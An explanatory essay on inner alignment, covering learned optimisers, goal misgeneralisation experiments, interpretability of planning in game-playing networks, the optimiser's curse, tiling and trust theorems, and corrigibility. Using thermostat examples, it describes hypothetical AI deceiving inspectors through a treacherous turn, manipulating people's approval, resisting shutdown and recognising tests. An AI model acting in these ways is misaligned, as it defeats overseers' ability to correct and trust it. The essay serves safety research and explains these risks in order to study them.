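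A network's internal objective can differ from the base objective because training selects for performance, so it can produce any internal objective that performs well enough. Once training ends, the base objective has no further effect on what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. But people have goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. The researchers offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

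"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective a system actually uses from the one its behaviour appears to serve. An observer can find an apparent objective for any system. Inner alignment concerns the objective in actual use, which only learned optimisers have.

### Optimisers that don't search

Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that this definition leaves out powerful controllers, and later named the two possibilities mesa-search and mesa-control. A mesa-searcher is a trained network that compares options internally, while a mesa-controller steers towards an outcome without comparing options. A mesa-controller may still have a model of the world and an explicit objective, as a guided missile can.

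Suppose the factory's test room never had a lamp. Designs that keep the sensor at 20–21 °C then did as well as designs that keep the room at 20–21 °C would have. In a bedroom with a lamp beside the sensor, the factory's thermostat leaves the room cold. This is the same kind of failure as in the maze, although the thermostat doesn't search.

A thermostat that does search could fail in a new way. Suppose it can switch both the heater and the lamp in each of the next eight hours, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 schedules, and it scores each schedule by the predicted sensor reading and the electricity bill. If the lamp can warm the sensor using less electricity than the heater, the best schedule may use the lamp and leave the heater off. The thermostat could find this schedule on its first night in the bedroom, even if no design had ever done anything similar in the test room.

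Search also makes it possible to plan deception. If the thermostat's model included an inspector who comes on Mondays and replaces any device that leaves the room cold, its search might find that it does best by heating the room only on Mondays. AI safety researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for cases where a system behaves well only until it can safely stop doing so. Demski thought a learned system was more likely to reason its way to a treacherous turn if it planned explicitly. A controller might be severely misaligned, but not by planning a treacherous turn. He cautioned that nobody understood learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

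The caution is justified, because a controller could learn the Monday rule if the factory's trials happened to favour it. The controller would then deceive the usual inspector but couldn't adjust to one who came on Thursdays. The distinction therefore matters most for systems that face kinds of oversight that were absent from their training.

Steven Byrnes describes a different arrangement, which he calls a steered optimiser. Programmers build the learning and planning algorithm themselves, whereas in the original account a base optimiser searches through possible algorithms and happens to find one that optimises. Another part of the system shapes the algorithm's goals while it learns, for example by sending rewards. The designers already know that such a system contains an optimiser, because they built it. But its goals may still differ from those the rewards were meant to instil, so it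 has an inner alignment problem too.

### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour learned optimisers. Their model measures optimisation in bits. Training can supply P bits in total, and a task comes in N versions that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on rules for each version, or on a network that supplies x bits of its own whenever it meets a version. Producing such a network costs f(x) bits, and the rest are divided among the N versions, so each version receives

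(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 versions, the best choice is x = 5, and the network supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 versions, the best x is 50, and the network supplies 50 of 125 bits. With 200 versions, it supplies all 100 bits. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it depends on some generous assumptions, including that learning to search takes the same amount of optimisation however varied the task is.

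They also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. The directions for one long maze take up a lot of space, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the network trains on only one maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, published in 2022, disputes this argument. Search may be short to describe, but it takes a lot of computation to run. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output, so whatever it uses to compare options is unavailable for a better set of rules. Gradient descent also doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this. The post concludes that trained networks are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe, but concedes that nobody really knows what kinds of program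 gradient descent favours. Its argument covers only search, so it leaves open whether training produces other kinds of optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to make learned optimisers less likely, and noted that gradient descent improves a network in small steps. If a search algorithm is useless until most of its parts are in place, gradient descent may never reach it. But they expected recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to make search easier because they can spread their computation over time.

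Recent language models have weakened the argument that inner search takes too much computation. Many of them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and according to one commenter, researchers who had dismissed search as inefficient were now enthusiastic about this. But a model can compare options in its written reasoning without comparing any within a single step, so the success of these models doesn't show that gradient descent builds search into the network. The objection to inner search still seems sound for simple tasks and limited compute, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a large network contains.

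The behavioural selection model explains which goals training produces, whether or not the network searches. In this model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the network reinforced in training or chosen for use. In the maze, seeking doors, seeking red things and seeking reward itself all lead to the same behaviour, so selection doesn't favour any one of them. Which one the network acquires then depends on other things, such as which is easiest to learn.

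### The right skills and the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration of such a tie uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

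Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something else. To distinguish this from incompetence, they use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. They tested the definition on paths through a grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being the work of an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

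More varied training helped. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication, in which agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze game with cheese near the top right-hand corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

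The CoinRun agents also show how hard it can be to identify the wrong goal an agent has learned. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and was used in training to improve the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases. Apparently, the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward and the actor had learned to move right. Anyone who had found the critic's estimates inside the agent and taken them for its goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

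These experiments don't show that the part of the agent that acts uses search or has an explicit objective, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A collection of rules could produce the same result. In a lunar-landing game where the pad is always red, an agent might learn separate rules for firing the thrusters depending on where the red ground is. It would then land expertly on any red patch without comparing plans.

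### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Several research groups have studied a recurrent network called DRC, which plays the game well and does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning algorithm, so it must have learned any planning it does.

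Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes on the network's activity at each square of the grid to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

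The way the routes developed also suggests evaluation. Several grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and some changed when the first version would have been blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, its plans became more accurate over the extra 15 rounds of computation. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation. They also found that its plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead.

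To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' patterns to the network's activity, marking the short route as one the agent would not use and the long route as the one to start on. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34% for random patterns of similar size. When the added patterns concerned where to push a box, the success rate was 56 to 81%, compared with 4 to 32% for random patterns.

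Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm. A channel in this network is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. They found 59 channels that store routes, most of them for one particular direction of movement. Wiping the stored contents of these channels reduced the share of levels solved by about 58%, while wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by about 11%. To allow for the difference in number, they also wiped a random 37 of the route channels, and this reduced it by 41%. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

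1. Connections that respond to the picture of the board start short pieces of route beside boxes, targets and the player.
2. Other connections lengthen each piece by a square at a time, and turn mainly when they can't continue straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. If two routes compete at the same square, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

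Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. They also used it to predict that strengthening the connections in step 2 would help the network hold longer routes. After they multiplied these connections by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 board.

They conclude that learned optimisers which act as agents exist. The evidence for search is strong, since the network develops alternatives, discards some and chooses between the rest. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The values along a route behave somewhat like estimates of how good it is, but the network also uses them to store the route, and no separate part scores complete plans before the network picks one. So whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

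If these values count as an objective, it differs from the training objective. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the values don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The difference does no harm on ordinary levels, but it means the network satisfies the training objective without representing all of it.

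It is unclear how far these results extend. The network's layout matches the board square by square, so researchers could guess where a plan would be and what it would look like. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in another kind of network and another game, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess and in language

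Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without a built-in search would probably have to learn something like one to play chess well. Researchers can test this on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through future positions, but its policy network, which proposes moves, can also play alone. It then processes each position once, without any external search, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

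In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied this policy network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White then checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, its activity should contain information about the rook move before it plays the knight move.

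Leela represents each square of the board separately, so Jenner and colleagues could interfere with one square at a time. They replaced the network's activity for that square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how this changed the odds of the correct first move. The effect was unusually large for the square where the third move would land. In one layer, replacing that square's activity lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Among squares with no such role, the largest reduction was only 0.55. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

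This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but search also requires comparing several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it does that. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does consider alternative sequences, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a great deal from one position to another. These studies found look-ahead and some signs of search in Leela, but they didn't find an explicit objective that its choice of move serves.

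A network can even find the right move and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end, and repeated Jenner's experiments on them. The effects were somewhat smaller but followed the same pattern, so the network was still looking ahead.

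Later layers overrode the correct move. Of the forgotten solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe play, and when they pushed the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. Leela's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of cases. The training target would also have put almost all its weight on the correct move. The preference for safe play is therefore a learned habit that usually helps the network meet its training objective but works against it in these puzzles, much as running to the right does in CoinRun.

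Evidence about language models is less complete. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often represents a possible final word for the second line before it starts writing that line. Changing this representation changed the line that followed. The result shows that a model can prepare an ending in advance, and having more than one candidate word active at once is a step towards search. But it doesn't show that the model scores complete lines against an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind are valid only for the prompt studied, whereas their own account of the Sokoban network is based on its connections and applies to any level.

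### Drawing conclusions from a search for search

A positive finding has to include an intervention, because a probe alone can't show that a network uses the information it contains. In the Sokoban network, attempts to change the agent's movements through an earlier group's probes worked only 21% of the time, compared with 53% for the corresponding channels, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that even a mechanism with causal effects may not determine the final choice. An investigator should therefore check how often the network's output follows the plan, especially where the plan differs from the network's usual behaviour.

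Once we know that a network searches, we still have to find out what it searches for by separating things that occurred together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. For the thermostat that simulates schedules, we could put a lamp beside the sensor and see whether the thermostat's plans keep the room warm or only the sensor. Access to the internals helps, because we can feed the thermostat's planner a false prediction of the room's temperature, then a false prediction of the sensor's reading, and see which changes the schedule it picks.

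The strength of a negative result as evidence depends on how often the method detects a search process when one is present. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a network contains one. Her method detects search in 60% of the networks that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. A positive result raises her estimate to 84%, but a negative result lowers it only to 15%. If the method detected search in 95% of the networks that have it, with the same false alarm rate, a negative result would lower her estimate to about 2%.

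Nobody knows these rates for large language models. One could estimate them by trying the method on networks with search built in, such as the game-playing network TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of an optimiser by design. The estimates would probably be too high, since a search designed by an engineer is likely to be easier to recognise than one produced by gradient descent.

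A reliable finding that a network contains no optimiser makes the network itself less likely to work out a new way to deceive its overseers. It doesn't show that the network has the right goal, because a controller without search can pursue the wrong one. The finding also covers only the part of the system that the investigator examined. Leela's policy network normally works inside an engine that does search, and a language model can compare plans in its written reasoning even if it can't compare them within a single step.

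## Judging whether an optimising system can be trusted

A person who would have made every choice a thermostat made last winter still has to decide whether to rely on it next winter. If it only compares the room temperature with two fixed numbers, its behaviour last winter is good evidence of what it will do. If it plans, it may consider many more heating schedules than before and follow one that nobody has seen. It might also be able to rewrite its own settings, so that she would be relying on a different device from the one she checked. It could even change what she accepts by getting her used to a colder room.

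### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a thermostat's planner estimates the value of N schedules and follows the one with the highest estimate. In fact all N are equally good. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner ends up with the schedule that has the largest error, so on average it overrates the winner:

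| Number of schedules | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The figure for two schedules follows from the fact that the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected error of zero, and two standard normal errors differ by 2/√π on average, so the winner's expected error is 1/√π, or 0.56. For large N the overrating grows roughly as √(2 ln N), slowly but without limit. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

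The curse shows that unbiased estimates can fail expectation endorsement, which requires an observer who learns that the estimate is x to expect x herself. An observer who knows that all the schedules are worth 0 will expect 0 whatever the planner's estimate is. The two requirements run in opposite directions:

- Unbiased: E(estimate | true value = v) = v
- Endorsed: E(true value | estimate = x) = x

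The winner is also overrated when some schedules really are better than others. Suppose the true values, like the errors, follow a standard normal distribution. Half of the variation in the estimates comes from the schedules and half from the errors, so an observer who learns that an estimate is x should expect a true value of x/2. With 100 schedules, the winner's estimate averages 3.55 and its true value averages 1.77. If the planner halves every estimate, the observer can endorse the results, because the winner is no longer overrated on average.

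Halving all the estimates doesn't change which schedule comes first, so the observer would choose the same schedule as the original planner, although she wouldn't believe its forecast. The forecast matters when there is an alternative outside the list. If setting the heater by hand is worth 2.5 for certain, a planner that forecasts 3.55 for its best schedule will reject that option and get 1.77. The order can also change if some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 3 whose error has a variance of 3 should shrink to 0.75, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a variance of 1 should shrink only to 1, so the second schedule is the better choice.

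Endorsing each estimate separately isn't always enough. Suppose again that all 100 schedules are equally good, but that their common value is unknown and drawn from a standard normal distribution. The observer would endorse any of the halved estimates if she saw it alone. But the highest of them averages 1.25 while the common value averages 0, because the other 99 estimates contain information about the winner that its own estimate leaves out. To avoid the winner's curse, the observer must still endorse the winner's estimate after seeing all the others.

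The curse is one of several ways optimisation spoils the measure it relies on. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified them in 2018 as variants of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the regressional variant, choosing the option that scores best on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, as the planner's choice does. In the extremal variant, the search reaches options so unusual that the measure no longer works for them. A planner whose model is accurate for ordinary schedules might pick one that switches the heater every few seconds and burns out the relay. In the causal variant, acting on the measure doesn't affect the goal, as when a thermostat warms its sensor with a lamp. In the adversarial variant, someone else exploits the measure, as when a tenant who wants more heat puts an ice pack on the sensor.

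Manheim later applied the classification to selection and control. Pure selection can fail because of errors in the measure or extreme values, but people usually have time to check the winner with another measure before using it. A controller acts on the world it measures, so it can also break the link between the measure and the goal, and the damage may be done before the readings show it. This is a reason to be more cautious about a planner that controls a heater than about the same planner when it only prints suggestions.

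### Trusting a later version of oneself

A planner that can modify itself would have to judge whether to leave a decision to its later self. Suppose a thermostat can fix tomorrow's setting tonight, with a 70% chance of being right, or wait and use tomorrow's reading, with a 90% chance. If its goal stays the same, it does better to wait. It can calculate this tonight without predicting which setting it will choose tomorrow.

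*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, so a thermostat might trust its later self with the heater and still want to change its clock. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor.

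Tiling matters for safety because a safeguard that a system would remove is only as strong as the barrier that stops the system from removing it. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) compares this to a fight with the system in which people must never give it a chance. But a safeguard is unlikely to tile by itself. If the argument for its survival depends on the system having accurate beliefs, those must survive too, and so must anything their survival depends on. Demski and colleagues therefore expect to study whole designs.

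The same definition covers a person deciding whether she would want to change an AI system, and an AI system deciding whether to interfere with a person. Self-trust is the simplest case because the two parties share their goals and much of their knowledge, but it is still difficult. Agents that follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, don't always trust themselves, because the theory can recommend switching to a different one.

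### From proof to probability

Early work on tiling studied agents that reason by proof. In one example, a controller acts only after proving the action safe, and installs a successor only after proving that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor also acts on proofs, so to approve one with the same axioms, the controller has to show that whatever those axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, which caused the five-and-ten problem discussed earlier, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the controller could show this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. A consistent controller can therefore approve only successors with weaker axioms, which in turn can approve only weaker ones. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust an equally strong successor the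 Löbian obstacle. According to *Working through a small tiling result*, the problem may be that a proof of fixed length has to establish that future proofs of any length can be trusted.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski has since lost interest in getting around the obstacle within logic. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that the solutions they need look less suspicious. He also thinks trying to prove every action safe is a mistake. He would rather prove properties of the whole system, under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and then check what happens if those assumptions are slightly false. This seems right for physical devices, since nobody can prove that a relay won't stick.

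An agent that assigns probabilities to everything faces a further difficulty, because it must also assign them to itself. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed tools for this, including reflective oracles. Such an oracle would let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, but no physical computer could provide one. Reflective oracles also avoid the hard part of the problem, which is trusting a successor whose actions the agent can't predict. A result about trust should allow for an agent in that position, which has to rely on more abstract reasoning about its successor's actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle.

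Logical induction, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, is a more realistic starting point. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities with further computation. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can otherwise offer a set of bets that is certain to take one's money, which assumes the bookmaker sees every logical consequence of one's beliefs. No real reasoner can do this, so logical induction requires only that the beliefs not be easy to exploit, given how long a betting strategy is to describe and how much computation it needs. Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

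A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, though, because it has not yet done much computation. This creates a difficulty for the decision theory that Demski and colleagues use in their theorems.

### What the trust theorems assume

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its present situation. In the standard example, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that updates on heads before deciding considers only the $10 loss and refuses. Before the toss, that agent would have wanted to commit itself to paying, because it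 couldn't trust its later self to pay.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, then the expected winnings are 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) for red. A UDT 1.0 agent therefore presses red whenever q is below 1/3, even though pressing green both times would win more.

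The first theorem in *Understanding Trust* shows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. It assumes only that the environment is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For example, instead of rewiring itself to heat on frosty nights, a thermostat could pretend to rewire itself and heat on those nights anyway. The theorem is sound but has little bearing on trust, because a single computation has already fixed every later response.

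The second theorem covers UDT 1.0. It adds the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. This assumption rules out traps like the two buttons, but Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with it because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is most of what they wanted to prove.

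Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its later decisions. It assumes that each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further self-modifications. Suppose a thermostat can solder its switch on a mild evening so that the heater will come on if there is frost. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder when the thermostat would heat during frost anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
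2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a response tonight and a response to frost.
3. The thermostat expects to do at least as well if its response to frost is "whatever belongs to the best combination", without knowing which response that is. Demski and colleagues call this faith in joint argmax.
4. It is certain that the best response to frost considered alone is also the one in the best combination.
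5. It is certain that it will choose the best response to frost considered alone, because it knows its own decision procedure. It can therefore leave that choice to its later self, and soldering gains nothing.

The same conclusion follows, in an appendix, from a simpler version of step 3 and a different version of step 4, under which learning one response never changes which other response is best.

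This is progress towards the Vingean principle, since the thermostat doesn't need to know what it will do in a frost. But step 3 is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle. The assumption can fail because of the optimiser's curse. If a thermostat's highest estimate among 100 equally good schedules is 2.51, but it knows how such estimates arise, it expects "whatever schedule scores highest" to be worth 0. It then lacks the self-trust that the theorem requires. A planner that corrected its estimates would avoid this problem, so calibration and self-trust are closely connected.

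An unsigned technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption. It first shows that if step 3 fails by at most ε, self-modification looks better by at most ε, which is easy to verify from the rest of the proof. The note then argues that for a suitable learning agent the gap shrinks to zero on average. This second argument needs much more machinery, including further conditions on how the agent learns and how its choices depend on one another, and deserves less weight until others have checked it.

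Another unrealistic feature is the division of actions into ordinary ones and self-modifications that are certain to work. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this division and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He describes this as an incremental improvement, but it is an important one for physical systems, because the heat from a heater can damage the circuit that controls it. Suppose turning the heater on has a 2% chance of scrambling a thermostat's memory, after which it would be right on half of the next 30 nights instead of 90% of them. The expected loss is 0.02 × 30 × 0.4 = 0.24 correct nights, which the thermostat can weigh against the benefit of heating tonight.

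### Agents that make mistakes

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, as long as the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its present utility function. Suppose such an agent controls a room's heating and could rewrite its goal so that any temperature counts as success. After the change it would accept a room at 8 °C. That is too cold by its present goal, so it does not make the change.

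Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed in 2020 that this doesn't hold for boundedly rational agents. They considered agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong goals, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. In the last three cases, the misalignment doesn't grow over time. But an agent that sometimes chooses badly may choose a modification that makes its successor choose worse, and performance can then deteriorate exponentially. As a rough illustration, if every version of a thermostat's software keeps 99% of its predecessor's performance, the hundredth successor keeps only about 37% of the original's. Someone who compared each version only with the one before wouldn't see an alarming drop, so she should also compare it with the original.

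The theorems in *Understanding Trust* are closer to Everitt's result than to Tětek's. The agents in these theorems may not know which actions they will take, but they maximise without error. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the theorems to agents with limited computation, but they offer only conjectures about how to do this. One difficulty is that UDT relies on prior beliefs, which are worthless in a logical inductor that has done very little computation. They want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous.

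A version of the coin example shows when this is so. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that an updateless agent lets new information affect its actions only when this seems good by its prior, and that it may refuse to do so if other agents could exploit how it responds. This is a drawback for a supervisor, who needs a system to respond to evidence even if the system undervalued that evidence in its prior.

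Demski has become more cautious about UDT. *Coherent Care* (2026) argues that one should judge a decision procedure only on problems it can face. In one problem, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers often get cancer although smoking doesn't cause it. An agent that follows causal decision theory will smoke, and if it knows this about itself, it can't believe that the usual statistics apply to its choice. Demski thinks there is something wrong with marking an agent down for its performance on a problem that doesn't match its beliefs. UDT does well by this standard, but only with a prior that somebody has to supply. He considers this a real drawback, particularly for trust between humans and AI systems, because the two may not even share the concepts needed to state a common prior.

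Demski writes in his current research description for the MATS mentoring programme that he has given questions about perfecting decision theory a lower priority. He now studies agents that do update, to get closer to what happens at AI companies. In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when the first should trust the second. The published theorems don't answer this, because they cover an agent's trust in itself.

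### Letting people make changes

People can correct a system's mistakes only if it lets them. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if, roughly, it doesn't try to interfere when people want to modify it or shut it down. Interference includes encouraging or manipulating people to make these changes as well as resisting them, so a controller that provokes its owner into switching it off is not corrigible.

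Demski describes corrigibility as the AI system trusting the human. He speculates that it is linked to absolute endorsement, in which an observer judges another's choices by their own utility function. An AI system that absolutely endorsed a person's actions should not object to that person changing its source code.

This is a fragile basis for corrigibility. Suppose a heating controller is 90% sure that the heater should stay on when a person reaches for the off switch. She reaches for it 80% of the time when turning the heater off is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that off is right rises from 10% to 64%, so the controller would also prefer to turn the heater off. If it had started out 99% sure, the probability would rise only to 14%, and it would prefer to keep the heater on. More evidence makes a good controller more confident, so it endorses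 fewer of her interventions. This does no harm as long as the controller is right, but people most need the switch when the controller is confident and wrong.

Making the system uncertain about its goal helps with this only if at least one of its hypotheses implies that it should stop. *Corrigibility* describes an agent with only two hypotheses about what people want: either a certain opiate gives them the most pleasure, or a certain stimulant does. When people resist the opiate, the agent may infer that they want the stimulant and give them that instead. It still resists being turned off, because neither hypothesis allows that people might not want drugs.

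Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility a system's only goal, instead of hoping that it follows from other goals. Such a system would protect itself only because it is its owner's tool, and a command to shut down would override this. It might also want to become more corrigible, so small errors in its corrigibility could shrink over time, in which case corrigibility would tile. This is still a hypothesis, and although Demski counts such arguments among the best available for safety, he notes that they are highly informal. Tětek's result is a reason for caution, because errors in a system that modifies itself can also grow.

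### Endorsement that goes wrong

A system that does only what people endorse can still do harm, because people sometimes endorse the wrong things. Demski uses the word "legitimacy" for what we care about in a mode of reasoning, such as a reliable tendency towards the truth. Endorsement relates to legitimacy roughly as an agent's utility function relates to what is actually good. Correct proofs and well-conducted science are legitimate. Taking a pill that makes one want to commit murder is not, although the person who took it might approve afterwards.

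Asking people whether they approve of a change can give the wrong answer both before and after it. Someone may hate mathematics homework and later be grateful for it because it led her to love the subject, but an addict may be just as glad to have found his drug. A thermostat could slowly produce approval like the addict's. If it lowers a room from 20.5 °C by a tenth of a degree a week, the room is at 18 °C after 25 weeks, and the tenants may never have noticed a change they wanted to reverse. They might now choose 18 °C themselves, though they could well have refused the plan if someone had described it to them at the start. When a system can influence its observers, we should at least show the whole sequence of changes to people it has not yet influenced and ask for their judgement.

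Demski thinks we would ideally align a system with legitimacy, and he accepts that some changes might be right even though we would never consent to them. But he thinks that in practice we can only align a system with particular forms of endorsement and hope they come close enough. Anyone who deliberately built a superintelligent system to override people's endorsement where it conflicted with legitimacy would be imposing their own guess about legitimate values on everyone else, which he calls bad behaviour.

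A system that waits for consent, as he proposes, will leave some good things undone. Waiting is still the better policy while nobody can define legitimacy precisely, because people can usually ask later for something they turned down but may be unable to undo a change they never agreed to. The argument is weaker when the system has influenced people into consenting, so it depends on keeping the system from manipulating them.

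### What behavioural tests can show

Developers can't yet use any of these theorems to approve a product. Nobody knows how to check whether a language model satisfies an assumption such as faith in joint argmax, and Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they offer significant practical advice. Developers rely mainly on behavioural tests, in which they put a model in many situations and record what it does. One serious failure in these tests may be reason enough not to release a model.

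A good test result is harder to interpret. If a system passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which the system will be used.

The optimiser's curse applies to developers too. Suppose they train 100 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 2% of cases, and test every version on 500 cases. A typical version fails 10 times. The best of the 100 fails only about 3 times on average, which suggests a failure rate of 0.6%. Testing that version on 500 new cases removes this error. But retesting doesn't help if the version recognises tests, because it will recognise the new ones as well.

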